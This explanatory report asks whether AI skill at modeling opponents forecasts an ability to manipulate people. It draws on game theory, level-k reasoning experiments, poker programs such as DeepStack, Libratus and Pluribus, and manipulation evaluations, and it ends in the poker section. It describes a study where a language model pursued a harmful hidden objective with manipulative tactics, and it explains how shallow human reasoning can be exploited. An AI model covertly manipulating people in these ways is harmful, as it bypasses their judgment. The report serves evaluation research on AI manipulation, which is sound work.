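# Does skill at modeling opponents predict an AI's ability to manipulate people?

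## What are opponent modeling, exploitation and manipulation, and what would make one a precursor of another?

An opponent model is a player's representation of another player's beliefs, goals or likely moves, which it uses to choose its own moves. The term comes from early work on competitive games such as chess, and researchers now apply it to models of any other agent, hostile or not. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) gives the example of a tutoring program that models a chess student to point out weaknesses in the student's play.

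Manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's judgment or exploits weaknesses in it, typically without their full awareness. A manipulator apparently has to know what will influence a person, so an AI system that gets very good at modeling people might also become able to manipulate them.

Measuring manipulation directly means letting an AI system try it on people, and research ethics limit how far such an experiment can go. For this reason, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, measured only outcomes well short of serious harm. Opponent modeling can be tested without harming anyone. If modeling skill were a precursor ability, meaning one whose measured level gives early warning of another, more dangerous ability, developers could use such a test to learn something about a system's ability to manipulate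 people.

### Models, best responses and equilibrium

Albrecht and Stone define a model as a function that takes in some of the history of an interaction and returns a prediction of the other agent's next move, its goal, or what kind of player it is. This definition covers a simple tally of past moves as well as a detailed theory of someone's mind. It also covers population models, which predict how people in general behave, and individual models, which predict how one particular person behaves.

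Let $u(a, b)$ be the average amount a player earns by playing strategy $a$ against strategy $b$. A strategy may pick moves at random with fixed probabilities.

- The best response to $b$ is the strategy $a$ that makes $u(a, b)$ as large as possible.
- A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies $(a^*, b^*)$ from which neither player can gain by changing only their own. For the first player this means $u(a^*, b^*) \geq u(a, b^*)$ for every $a$.
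- In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side wins what the other loses, the value of the game is $v = u(a^*, b^*)$. A player who sticks to equilibrium play averages at least $v$ against anybody.
- The exploitability of $b$ is $\varepsilon(b) = \max_a u(a, b) - v$. This is how much $b$ loses, relative to the value of the game, against its best response.
- Exploitation is earning more than equilibrium play would, by using a specific weakness of the other player: $u(a, b) > u(a^*, b)$.

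### A worked example

Suppose the winner of each round of rock-paper-scissors gains 1 point and the loser loses 1. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose each move with probability 1/3, and the value of the game is 0.

Suppose an opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Paper beats rock and loses to scissors, so always playing paper earns 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 per round. Always playing rock earns 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, and always playing scissors earns 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25. Paper is the best response. Equilibrium play averages the three results and earns 0, so it doesn't exploit the opponent's preference for rock.

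The trouble comes if the opponent notices and switches to scissors.

| Strategy | Earnings while the opponent favors rock | Earnings after the switch to scissors | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always paper | 0.25 | −1 | 1 |
| Paper two thirds, rock one third | 0.17 | −0.33 | 0.33 |

The opponent's exploitability was only 0.25, but a player who exploits it fully takes on an exploitability of 1. If the opponent will either keep the old habit or switch to scissors, always playing paper does better on average than equilibrium play only when the chance of the old habit is above 80%. The mixture in the last row keeps two thirds of the gain with a third of the risk. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) makes the same point about larger games, where a full best response to an estimated strategy can do very badly if the estimate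 is wrong. Designers of poker programs have spent a lot of effort on this trade-off.

A player also needs a way to build the model. *Nonparametric Strategy Test* (2023) describes the usual method, which is to count the opponent's past moves. If an opponent has played rock 25 times, paper 60 times and scissors 15 times in 100 rounds, scissors is the best response, and it would earn 0.35 per round against those frequencies. But counting fails against an opponent who plays rock, paper and scissors in strict rotation. The counts come out at a third each, the same as in equilibrium play, although a player who tracks the order can win every round. So the patterns a player can exploit depend on what its model can represent.

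In *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors*, Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023) measured the average results and worst losses of 43 programs, most of them old competition entries, in matches of 1,000 rounds. Random play scored 0. Always playing paper lost 613 points per match on average and 999 against its worst opponent. The best program, Greenberg, runs many predictors of its opponent at once and switches to whichever has been working. It won 288 points per match on average and lost only about 4 to the program that did best against it. Good modeling can therefore exploit opponents heavily at low risk, at least within a known population. Some patterns of play are also shared across the population. A neural network trained on the play of 30 of the programs predicted 56% of the moves in games among the others, compared with a third for random guessing.

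People also exploit patterns in each other's play. In *Recursive Adversarial Reasoning in the Rock, Paper, Scissors Game*, Brockbank and Vul had pairs of people play 300 rounds and found strong evidence of this.

### What manipulation adds, and the dispute over it

A player who chooses paper against an opponent who favors rock profits from an existing habit. She doesn't change how the opponent thinks, and she wants the habit to continue. Exploitation concerns how much a player gains, whereas manipulation is a way of changing what a person believes or does, and it doesn't have to leave that person worse off.

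Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does through communication, by fair or unfair means. Akbulut and colleagues treat manipulation as a harmful subset of it. Rational persuasion offers facts and sound reasons and leaves the person to weigh them, while manipulation bypasses or impairs that judgment, for instance by taking advantage of a cognitive bias or misrepresenting the facts.

Researchers disagree about where to draw the line between manipulation and other kinds of influence, as the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) groups most philosophical proposals into three families, each of which has trouble with ordinary examples. The first defines manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. In its best-known version, the influence does this by being hidden,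 but nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure happen in plain view. The second defines manipulation as trickery that gives the target a false belief or an inappropriate emotion, but a nagging teenager need not trick anyone. The third defines it as pressure short of coercion, which leaves out pure misdirection. The philosopher Robert Noggle has tried to unite the cases by arguing that manipulation always induces a mistake, while Shlomo Cohen denies that any set of necessary and sufficient conditions can define it.

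Defining manipulation by AI raises the further problem of intent. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) describe possible definitions along four axes (incentives, intent, covertness and harm) and find unsolved problems in measuring each one.

Some experimental evidence suggests that influence is more effective when it is hidden. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people seek advice from a language model that was pursuing a harmful hidden objective. For some of them, the chat window named the model's manipulative tactics and hidden incentives as they appeared. Those people's beliefs moved 78% less toward the model's objective. This fits the covertness view, though warnings might also make honest advice less persuasive. The experiment can't settle whether an open guilt trip counts as manipulation,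 but defining manipulation as influence that is *typically* hidden allows for open cases.

### A bluff, a salesman and a doctor

A poker player with a weak hand bets heavily, hoping to win the pot by making her opponent think the hand is strong and fold. On the trickery view this is manipulation, because she is trying to create a false belief, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that trickery within a game may not be wrong at all. On the definition used here it is marginal, because the opponent knows that any bet may be a bluff and can weigh that before deciding. Bluffing isn't always exploitation, since equilibrium poker strategies include bluffs at a rate that doesn't depend on the opponent. Bluffing more often because a particular opponent scares easily is exploitation, and it plays on a weakness in that opponent's judgment. It differs from everyday manipulation mostly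 because both players agreed to the game.

Suppose a car salesman notices that a customer keeps asking about fuel, so he shows her accurate running costs. That is rational persuasion, and it works better because he read her well. Suppose he also notices that she is embarrassed about money, and remarks that people in her position usually take the cheaper car. If she buys the expensive one to escape the embarrassment, he has manipulated her, although his model of her was equally good both times. Real conversations often contain both kinds of influence, which is why *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) calls the distinction hard to sustain in practice.

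A doctor knows that her patient wants above all to keep working in his garden, so she explains honestly how the operation would affect that. She has modeled him, planned what to say and changed his mind, and few people would object. But some evidence suggests that patients agree to an operation more readily when they hear of a 90% survival rate than of a 10% fatality rate. A doctor who picks the survival figure because it gets a yes says nothing false, but she is still using a quirk in the patient's judgment. Defenders of such framing point out that she has to state the risk one way or the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that a passenger on a crowded train can't avoid bumping into people either, and this doesn't entitle him to shove a rival out of the door. Even if the framing is manipulation, it may well serve the patient's interests, so it need not be exploitation.

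### From predicting a person to acting against them

Getting from a model of someone to harmful manipulation takes three steps: predicting the person, finding an action that uses the prediction, and taking that action against the person's interests.

In rock-paper-scissors, anyone who can predict rock knows to play paper. In bigger games, turning a prediction into a good move is hard enough that designers have often built separate modules for the two jobs. *StratFormer* (Caen, Winands and Soemers, 2026) combined both in one network for a small poker game but still trained them in sequence. In the first phase, the network learned to predict its opponents while the program played equilibrium poker with some random moves. It learned to depart from equilibrium and profit from its predictions only in the second phase. At the end of the first phase, the program had a working opponent model but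 did not use it to exploit anyone.

The gap is even wider with people because there are so many things one could say to them. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others. According to *Planning with Theory of Mind* (2022), psychologists have traditionally explained it as a tool for prediction, but people also use it to plan how to change what others think and do. Such planning requires a causal model of the mind and a search through innumerable possible actions. Planning skill can also exceed modeling skill. In *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) found that o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024, planned persuasion better than people did when it already had the other party's preferences, but worse when it had to find them out.

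Acting against the person depends on goals as well as ability. The salesman was able to manipulate his customer before he decided to do it. Alon (2026), in *Theory-of-Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games*, identifies deception as a danger in games where the players' interests partly conflict. Carroll and colleagues note that even when training rewards influence over people, a system may not learn to pursue it, because it lacks the data or capacity. Akbulut and colleagues separately measure how often a model uses manipulative tactics (its propensity) and how far people's beliefs and behavior change (its efficacy).

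### Four things "precursor" could mean

Calling modeling a precursor of manipulation may mean that it is *necessary* for manipulation. In that case, a low score on a modeling test would be reassuring. The claim would gain support if a system's manipulation stopped working when we removed its information about the target or damaged its ability to use that information. A system that manipulated people effectively while modeling them badly would refute it. One possible counterexample, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is an algorithm that tries out variations of a website's content and notifications and keeps whatever raises engagement. It could settle on manipulative designs without representing anybody's beliefs. The winning design could be considered a model of the population, but if everything that works on people counts as a model of them, the claim becomes true by definition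 and can't be tested. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) challenges a narrower, more testable version of the claim, at least for persuasion.

Modeling might instead be *sufficient*, so that any good enough modeler can manipulate. This claim covers only ability, because whether a system does manipulate people also depends on its goals. If it is true, systems above some level of modeling skill will succeed when instructed to manipulate, and training a system on modeling alone will make it better at manipulation. A system that predicted people accurately but failed to manipulate them when instructed to would be evidence against the claim. Such a failure could easily happen if manipulation also requires fluency, factual knowledge or the target's trust.

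A weaker claim is that the two abilities *correlate* across systems. An evaluator could look for a correlation by scoring many systems on both, and could use it without knowing its cause. However, general ability could produce the correlation. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which persuasiveness rose by about 1.8 percentage points with every tenfold increase in training compute, so anything else that improves with compute, including arithmetic, will tend to correlate with persuasiveness. The correlation is evidence about modeling in particular only if it holds among systems with similar general ability. In nine studies with 10,101 participants, Akbulut and colleagues found that the frequency of manipulative tactics did not consistently predict success at changing people's beliefs and behavior. They had reasoned that if the tactics were strong predictors, developers could simply watch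 for them before releasing a model. Modeling skill is further removed from the outcome than the tactics are, so these results don't support using it as a predictor.

Finally, modeling skill can give early warning only if it appears *before* manipulative power. To show this, successive versions of AI systems would have to reach a set level of modeling skill before they gained manipulative power. The interval would have to be long enough to act in and roughly the same from one developer to the next. The claim would fail if the two arrived together or in reverse order. An evaluator could produce the right order by accident, because systems will always reach a low enough threshold for modeling first. Appearing first is also not enough to make a skill a useful warning. Language models could spell long before they could manipulate anybody, but a spelling test would be useless for predicting manipulation.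 A useful modeling score would have to rise shortly before manipulative power does, and stay low in systems that never acquire it.

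## How many steps ahead do people reason, and what does a player gain by knowing it?

One of the simplest models of how a population of people plays games has a single parameter, the average number of steps ahead that people reason. Economists arrived at it through a guessing game. Each member of a group picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the group's average wins a prize. To guess well, a player has to predict what the others will pick.

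A player who expects the others to pick at random expects an average of 50 and guesses 33. One who expects everybody to reason that way guesses 22, and one more step leads to 15. Repeating this reasoning without end leads to 0. Everyone choosing 0 is the only Nash equilibrium, because otherwise whoever guessed highest would do better by guessing lower.

In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) had 67 people play this game in groups of 15 to 18 for a prize of 20 German marks. Nobody chose 0. The average guess was about 37, so the best guess was two thirds of that, about 25. In other groups, she used one half or four thirds instead of two thirds.

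The guesses clustered around particular numbers. If $p$ is the fraction, $n$ steps of reasoning from a starting point of 50 lead to a guess of $50p^n$. In the groups with one half or two thirds, almost half of the guesses were close to the numbers for one or two steps, and few fell in between. Only 6 to 10% of guesses reached three steps or more. The clusters also moved when the fraction changed, so people weren't just picking favorite numbers.

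### From steps to levels

The level-k model generalizes this pattern to any game in which people move without seeing each other's choices. A level-0 player does not reason about others, and modelers usually assume she picks at random. A level-1 player best-responds to level 0, a level-2 player best-responds to level 1, and so on.

Stahl and Wilson (1995), in *On Players Models of Other Players*, tested a theory of this kind in two-player games with three moves per player. They sorted participants into types by how they model other players. The results supported a family of five types with limited reasoning, and rejected a type who predicts everybody correctly. *On the persistence of strategic sophistication* (Georganas, Healy and Weber, 2015) summarizes an earlier experiment by Stahl and Wilson, in which about a quarter of the players were at level 1, half were at level 2, a quarter played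 the equilibrium, and almost nobody was at level 0.

The level-k model has an odd feature. A level-3 player believes that everyone else is at level 2, although most people are not. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, proposed that each player instead best-responds to a mixture of all the lower levels. They assumed that the share of players at level $k$ follows a Poisson distribution:

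$$f(k) = \frac{e^{-\tau}\tau^k}{k!}$$

Here $\tau$ is the average level. The formula implies that $f(k)/f(k-1) = \tau/k$, so each further step loses a larger proportion of the players. This is plausible if every step puts more strain on working memory. A level-$k$ player knows the relative sizes of the groups below her, but believes that nobody reasons as far as she does. In her view, the share of players at a lower level $h$ is

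$$g_k(h) = \frac{f(h)}{f(0) + f(1) + \dots + f(k-1)}$$

Camerer and colleagues estimated $\tau$ separately for 60 games of several kinds. The median was 1.55, and the middle half of the estimates lay between 0.98 and 2.21. They recommend 1.5 as a general guess for new games.

### The winning guess

With $\tau$ at 1.5, the formula gives the share of players at each level, and the guesses in the two-thirds game follow from it.

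| Level | Share of players | Guess in the level-k model | Guess in the cognitive hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 50 on average | 50 on average |
| 1 | 33% | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25% | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 13% | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 or more | 7% | 9.9 or less | 22.3 to 22.8 |

A level-2 player in the cognitive hierarchy believes that 40% of the others are at level 0 and 60% at level 1, because those two groups are in the ratio 22 to 33. She therefore expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40 and guesses two thirds of that, 26.7. A level-3 player also counts the level-2 players, so she expects an average of 35.9 and guesses 23.9.

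The average over all players is 33.5, so the winning guess is 22.3. A player who guesses 0, the equilibrium, misses by 22.3, while a level-1 player misses by only 11. Every guess from 1 to 44 is closer than 0. In a large group, the player who guessed 0 would beat only some of the random guessers and finish behind about seven people in eight.

Now suppose that everybody else is at level 1 and guesses 33.3. The winning guess is 22.2, which is what a level-2 player picks. A level-3 player picks 14.8 and misses by 7.4. The equilibrium guess misses by 22.2, twice as much as the level-1 guess. In the level-k model, the best depth is one step beyond the other players. Georganas and colleagues saw this in their experiment, where level-2 players earned the most because most of the others were at level 1.

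But in the cognitive hierarchy model, reasoning more steps ahead does no harm. As a player's level rises, her beliefs get closer to the true mixture of levels among the other players, and her guesses settle at the winning number. In the level-k model, beliefs get further from the truth as the level rises. So a deep reasoner does badly because her model of the other players is wrong. An AI system could be excellent at working out equilibria and still lose to people in this game because it expected them to play the equilibrium too.

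### What the prediction is worth

Camerer and colleagues also calculated how much a player would gain by using their model. For each of five sets of experimental games, they estimated $\tau$ from the other four sets and worked out what a player would have earned by best-responding to the model's forecast. This player would have earned 7 to 9% more than the participants did in four of the sets and 40% more in the fifth. Equilibrium play would have raised earnings by 2 to 6% in those four sets and lowered them by 5% in the fifth.

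The one-number model therefore earned more than equilibrium play in all five sets, exploiting opponents through a model of the population with no knowledge of the individual. It captured between 17 and 71% of what a player could have gained by knowing exactly how often people chose each move. Its advantage over equilibrium is fairly general. *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, a survey, concludes that level-k and cognitive hierarchy models often predict people's first responses to a game better than equilibrium does.

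The number has to suit the people, though. Camerer and colleagues collected results of the two-thirds game from very different groups:

| Group | Average guess | Estimated $\tau$ | Best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company chief executives | 37.9 | 1.0 | 25 |
| 80-year-olds | 37.0 | 1.1 | 25 |
| US high school students | 32.5 | 1.6 | 22 |
| Economists with doctorates | 27.4 | 2.3 | 18 |
| Portfolio managers | 24.3 | 2.8 | 16 |
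| Game theorists | 19.1 | 3.7 | 13 |

Several of these groups were small (20 chief executives and 16 economists), so the estimates are rough. Still, a player who relied on the usual $\tau$ of 1.5 would guess 22 and miss the target by about 9 when playing against game theorists. A guess of 0 would miss by 13 even against them.

Shallow reasoning can also make people accept bad bets. In one experiment that Camerer and colleagues discuss, a first player learned only that the state was A or B, each equally likely. If both players agreed to bet, he would win 32 in state A and lose 28 in state B, which looks like a good bet if he ignores what the second player knows. She knew when the state was A and would refuse to bet then, since she could only lose. The bet could therefore go ahead only in state B, where the first player loses. Still, 77% of first players in this position bet, while none of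 the second players bet in state A.

The first player's mistake is to ignore what the other side knows. Someone who expects this mistake can profit from it, and might try to cause it. Camerer and colleagues mention a model by the economist Vincent Crawford in which rational players misrepresent their intentions because some people can be fooled.

### Is a person's level a stable trait?

An adversary could gain more if each person's level stayed the same from game to game, because it could watch someone play one game and predict how she would play the next. Georganas and colleagues tested whether levels persist by having 116 students play ten games without hearing the results.

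Four of the ten games were "undercutting" games. In one of them, each of two players names a number from 1 to 7. A player wins $10 from the other by naming 4 when the other's number is above 4, or by naming exactly one less than the other's number when it is 4 or lower. A level-1 player names 4, a level-2 player 3 and a level-3 player 2, so you can tell a player's level from a single choice. The other six were two-player guessing games in which each player tried to come close to a given multiple of the other's guess.

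The researchers calculated how often a student showed the same level in two different games and compared this with the rate expected if levels were random.

| Comparison | Same level both times | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Two undercutting games | 58% | 26% |
| Two guessing games | 35% | 31% |
| Undercutting games against guessing games | 27% | 29% |

Students' levels were fairly stable within the undercutting games, but barely more stable than chance within the guessing games. Neither the levels nor the students' ranking carried over from one kind of game to the other. A student who showed a higher level than another in the undercutting games was slightly less likely to do so in the guessing games. An adversary who knew a student's level in one kind of game would have known almost nothing about her level in the other.

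Other studies found that people's levels were more stable, mostly across games of similar form. Camerer told Georganas and colleagues that in a set of 22 games, people's average level in the first half explained 37% of the variation in their average level in the second half. Stahl and Wilson estimated each person's type from nine games and checked it on three more. They counted 35 of 48 people as stable, but required only a 15% probability that the person still had the same type.

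Many students in the guessing games may not have been reasoning in levels at all. Only 14% of their guesses exactly matched the prediction for any level. The statistical method assigned the rest to whichever level fitted best, and Georganas and colleagues point out that it would often label even random guesses as level 1. In an earlier experiment with the same type of game, 49% of guesses matched exactly. But its participants had first gone through long instructions and a test on calculating best responses, which may have taught them to reason in levels.

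The students also took five short tests, including one of general intelligence and one of memory, but none reliably predicted their levels. The test most relevant to manipulation, which the researchers connect with theory of mind, measured how well students recognized emotions from photographs of people's eyes. Students at levels 0 and 1 in the undercutting games scored lower on it, but the relationship disappeared in the guessing games. Skill at reading faces and skill at predicting moves seem to be at most loosely related in people.

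### How depth changes with the opponent

The level at which a person plays reflects both her ability and her beliefs about the other players. Someone who guesses 22 in the two-thirds game may be unable to reason further, or she may reason all the way to 0 but expect the others to stop at 33. She might then reason further against a stronger opponent, so an adversary who takes her for a shallow reasoner could be badly wrong.

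The two-player version of the game helps separate the explanations. With two players, the lower guess always wins, so 0 is at least as good as any other number whatever the opponent does. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, had 72 students play two such games, one with a multiplier of two thirds and one with a multiplier of one half. Only 16 ever chose 0. This suggests that many people's reasoning really is limited, although a student who is sure their opponent will guess 40 loses nothing by guessing 20.

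Beliefs about the opponent also matter. In an experiment by Agranov and others that Barak and Costa-Gomes cite, people chose lower numbers against graduate students than against undergraduates. Georganas and colleagues had their students play each game against the people with the best and worst test results in the room. Levels were higher against the stronger opponent in the undercutting games but did not change in the guessing games. Stakes seem to matter too. In a small comparison by Camerer and colleagues, the estimate of $\tau$ roughly doubled when the stakes rose from $1 to $4 per round.

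Barak and Costa-Gomes also examined what people expect of language models. The same 72 students played the two-thirds game in groups of three, first against two other students and later against ChatGPT and Claude. Their average guess was 29 against people and 23 against the language models. Half the students guessed lower against the models, and the share choosing 0 rose from 4% to 15%. When asked to explain their choice, six of the eleven students who chose 0 said the models could reason their way to it. Four expected the models to cooperate by choosing the same number and sharing the prize.

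Everybody played against people first, so some of the change could come from practice. In one of the four sessions, the game against people was the first task. Without that session, the difference in averages shrinks to 4 points and is no longer statistically significant. The increase in zeros is somewhat more robust, with their share still rising from 6% to 17%.

Both language models, ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2, guessed 50. The students who chose 0 had modeled their opponents wrongly, but they still won, because in a group of three a low guess pulls the average down a lot. A guess of 0 against two guesses of 50 makes the average 33.3 and the target 22.2, which is closer to 0 than to 50. Any guess below 50 would have won. The students' expectations may suit later systems better, since *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) reports that language models tend to guess closer to the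 equilibrium than people do. However, *CHBench* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2025) estimated average levels of only about 0.4 to 1.3 for six older models in other games.

These experiments show that people reason differently depending on whom they think they face. An AI system predicting a person's moves in a game would therefore also need to account for what she believes about the system. If she takes it for a simple chatbot, she may reason less deeply than she would against a reputed expert.

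### What the models leave out

Level-k models leave out much of what a manipulator would want to know. They allow little room for random error, for example. In the basic cognitive hierarchy model, every player above level 0 chooses the best response to her beliefs without fail. Real people make mistakes, and a rival theory called quantal response equilibrium assumes that players choose better moves more often than worse ones and correctly anticipate how often others will err. Camerer and colleagues found that adding such noise to their cognitive hierarchy model usually improved its predictions only a little. But in the guessing games of Georganas and colleagues, 86% of choices matched no level and had to be attributed to noise.

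They also leave out emotion. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects. If she rejects, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money should accept any positive offer, and she can see this without predicting anyone. Yet people often reject offers below about 30% of the sum, as Teo notes. Predicting these rejections requires a model of what people consider fair, however many steps they reason.

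The models also describe first attempts, before any learning. Nagel had each group play four rounds, announcing the results after each. In the four groups whose target was two thirds of the average, the median guess fell from between 28 and 35 in the first round to between 3 and 10 in the last. Measured from the previous round's average, the most common depth was still two steps, so guesses fell because the starting point did, not because people were reasoning more deeply. Nagel explained most of the changes with a simple rule, by which people who had guessed too high relative to the previous average aimed lower the next time, and people who had guessed too low aimed higher. Stahl (1996), in *Boundedly Rational Rule Learning in a Guessing Game*, fitted the same data with a model in which players switch to whichever step-rule has been performing better. Under either explanation, an opponent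 model goes out of date quickly. The best guess in the first round, 25, would have been far too high in the fourth.

The players in these experiments choose without talking to each other, whereas most manipulation happens in conversation. Researchers have applied level-k models to games in which one player sends the other a message, and these models can help predict whether the receiver will believe it. But a person's level doesn't show what she cares about, whom she trusts or which words would change her mind.

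## How can a program beat people at poker, with and without modeling them?

Between 2016 and 2019, three computer programs beat professional poker players while using almost no information about them. Each program developed its strategy by playing against itself. Other programs, which build a model of a particular opponent, can win far more from a weak player, but they need a lot of data and can lose heavily when the model is wrong.

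In two-player Texas hold'em, each player gets two private cards, and five public cards are dealt in stages, with four rounds of betting. On her turn, a player can fold and give up the pot, call by matching the opponent's bet, or raise. If nobody folds, the better hand wins. Limit poker fixes the size of each bet, so the game has about $10^{14}$ decision points. No-limit poker lets a player bet anything up to all her chips, which raises the number to more than $10^{160}$.

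Researchers measure results in thousandths of a big blind per hand, where the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open each hand. A player who folds every hand loses 750. Professionals consider a win rate of 50 sizable.

### Finding an equilibrium by self-play

All three programs use counterfactual regret minimization, a method that starts from random play and improves by going back over each decision. In outline, it works like this:

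1. Give every available move the same probability.
2. Simulate a hand in which the program plays both sides.
3. At each decision of one player, calculate what every available move would have earned, and compare it with what the player earned on average with her current probabilities.
4. Add the difference to a running total for that move, called its regret.
5. From then on, choose moves in proportion to their regrets, ignoring any that are negative.
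6. Repeat many times, switching between the players, and keep the average of all the strategies along the way.

Let $s$ be everything a player can see when she decides: her own cards, the public cards and the bets so far. If $v_t(s, m)$ is what move $m$ would have earned in round $t$, and $v_t(s)$ is the average under the current strategy, then the regret after $T$ rounds and the next probability of the move are

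$$R_T(s, m) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[ v_t(s, m) - v_t(s) \right], \qquad \sigma_{T+1}(s, m) = \frac{\max(R_T(s, m), 0)}{\sum_{m'} \max(R_T(s, m'), 0)}$$

The values are "counterfactual" because they concern moves the player might not have made. The program can calculate them because it has both sides' strategies.

Suppose a player with a weak hand starts by folding, calling and raising a third of the time each. In the first simulated hand, folding would have lost 1 chip, calling would have lost 4, and raising would have won 2 because the opponent would have folded. The average is a loss of 1, so the regrets are 0 for folding, −3 for calling and 3 for raising. Only raising has a positive regret, so the player always raises next time. This time the opponent calls, and the raise loses 8, while folding would again have lost 1 and calling 4. This adds 7 to the regret for folding and 4 to that for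 calling. The totals are now 7 for folding, 1 for calling and 3 for raising, so the player next folds 64% of the time, calls 9% and raises 27%.

It may not be obvious why this leads to an equilibrium. Suppose that after many rounds the first player earned $\bar{u}$ on average, and that neither player could have averaged more than $\delta$ better by sticking to any single strategy. Let $\bar{a}$ and $\bar{b}$ be the two players' average strategies. Then

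$$\max_a u(a, \bar{b}) \leq \bar{u} + \delta \quad \text{and} \quad \min_b u(\bar{a}, b) \geq \bar{u} - \delta$$

Subtracting the second from the first shows that the exploitabilities of $\bar{a}$ and $\bar{b}$ add up to at most $2\delta$. The method makes $\delta$ shrink toward zero, so the average strategies approach an equilibrium. This argument requires a two-player zero-sum game, so the guarantee doesn't extend to games with more players.

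### Bluffing without psychology

The resulting strategies include bluffs, as in Kuhn poker, a tiny research game played with a jack, a queen and a king. Each of two players puts 1 chip in the pot, gets one card, and may bet 1 more chip. *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) lists the game's equilibrium strategies. If the first player checks (declines to bet), the second player always bets with a king and bluffs with a jack one time in three.

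A first player with a queen then knows that one bet in four is a bluff. If she calls, she wins 3 chips when the other card is a jack and loses 1 otherwise, so on average she gains 0.25 × 3 − 0.75 × 1 = 0, the same as if she folds. The bluffer has chosen a rate she can't exploit, and he didn't need to know whether she scares easily. A program can therefore bluff well without representing what a particular person believes.

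### DeepStack, Libratus and Pluribus

No-limit hold'em is too large to solve completely, so programs usually rely on abstraction, which means treating similar hands or similar bets, such as $100 and $101, as the same. But a program that groups them too coarsely has weaknesses. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) describes tests of four programs that relied on abstraction. Against an opponent who knew their strategies, all four could lose over three big blinds (the larger forced bet) per hand, four times as much as they would lose by always folding.

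DeepStack solves the next part of the game by regret minimization each time it has to act, rather than storing a complete strategy. A neural network estimates the value of positions further ahead. The researchers trained the network on 11 million randomly generated poker situations, without any human games. The test that had found large weaknesses in the older programs found none in DeepStack, although it gives only a lower bound on exploitability.

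In late 2016, 33 professionals from 17 countries played a total of 44,852 hands against DeepStack. It won 492 thousandths of a big blind per hand, or 486 after a statistical correction for luck. It won 394 per hand from the 11 professionals who finished the requested 3,000 hands, and beat ten of them by a statistically significant margin. Only the top three professionals won prizes, so some of the others may not have tried very hard. Brown and Sandholm (2017), who built Libratus, also point out that these professionals did not specialize in the two-player no-limit game.

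In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four top specialists in that game. The specialists were playing for a share of $200,000. Libratus beat each of them individually and won an average of 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand overall. It finished $1,766,250 in chips ahead, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*.

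Pluribus extended the approach to six-player poker. Brown and Sandholm (2019) tested it against professionals who had each won more than $1 million at the game. Against five professionals, one copy of Pluribus won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 10,000 hands, with a standard error of 25. When five copies played against one professional, the copies won an average of 32 thousandths per hand over another 10,000 hands, with a standard error of 15. These margins are much less certain than those of Libratus. Computing Pluribus's basic strategy took eight days on one server and would have cost about $144 at cloud prices.

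| Program | What it took from its opponents' play |
|---|---|
| DeepStack | Nothing beyond the bets in the current hand |
| Libratus | The bet sizes that the professionals used most, collected each day |
| Pluribus | Nothing beyond the bets in the current hand |

DeepStack's strategy is fixed, though it picks moves at random with set probabilities. It tracks how likely it would have been to reach the current position with each hand it could hold, and how much the opponent could expect to win with each hand they could hold. Neither set of numbers changes when the opponent acts, and DeepStack keeps no estimate of which cards the opponent holds.

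Pluribus doesn't adapt to its opponents or track who they are. When it looks ahead, it assumes that each player may continue with the strategy Pluribus computed in advance, or with one of three versions of it that fold, call or raise more often. This is a crude population model that the designers specified, not one learned from watching anyone play. The professionals had more information, because in the games with five of them at the table, each player kept the same alias throughout, so they could study the habits of Pluribus and of one another.

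Libratus did adapt somewhat. Its strategy for the early betting rounds covered a limited set of bet sizes, and it rounded other bets to the nearest one. Each night, it computed equilibrium responses to some of the sizes that the professionals had used most often and that it had covered worst. The professionals' search for weaknesses thus guided its repairs. Brown and Sandholm stress that these repairs work against all opponents.

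For some bet sizes, Libratus went further and computed its response on the assumption that the opponent would use only that size. Brown and Sandholm call this riskier and "even exploitative", and Libratus used such a response only if the opponent did bet that size most of the time. Libratus tracked which bet sizes its opponents used but hardly modeled their thinking, and Brown and Sandholm conclude that "to a first approximation" it did not exploit them.

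### Where the winnings come from

Equilibrium play can win at poker, unlike in rock-paper-scissors, because some mistakes, such as calling with a hopeless hand, lose money even to an opponent who isn't trying to exploit them. Near-equilibrium play beats professionals because they make enough of these mistakes.

But equilibrium play doesn't profit from every mistake. Murgoci and colleagues calculated how much equilibrium play and a best response would each earn against some simple programs in Kuhn poker.

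| Opponent in Kuhn poker | Equilibrium play | Best response |
|---|---|---|
| Never bets or calls | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| Calls far too often | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| Always bluffs with a jack and always calls with a queen | 0 | 0.25 |
| Bets or calls only with a king | 0 | 0.25 |

*Average chips won per hand.*

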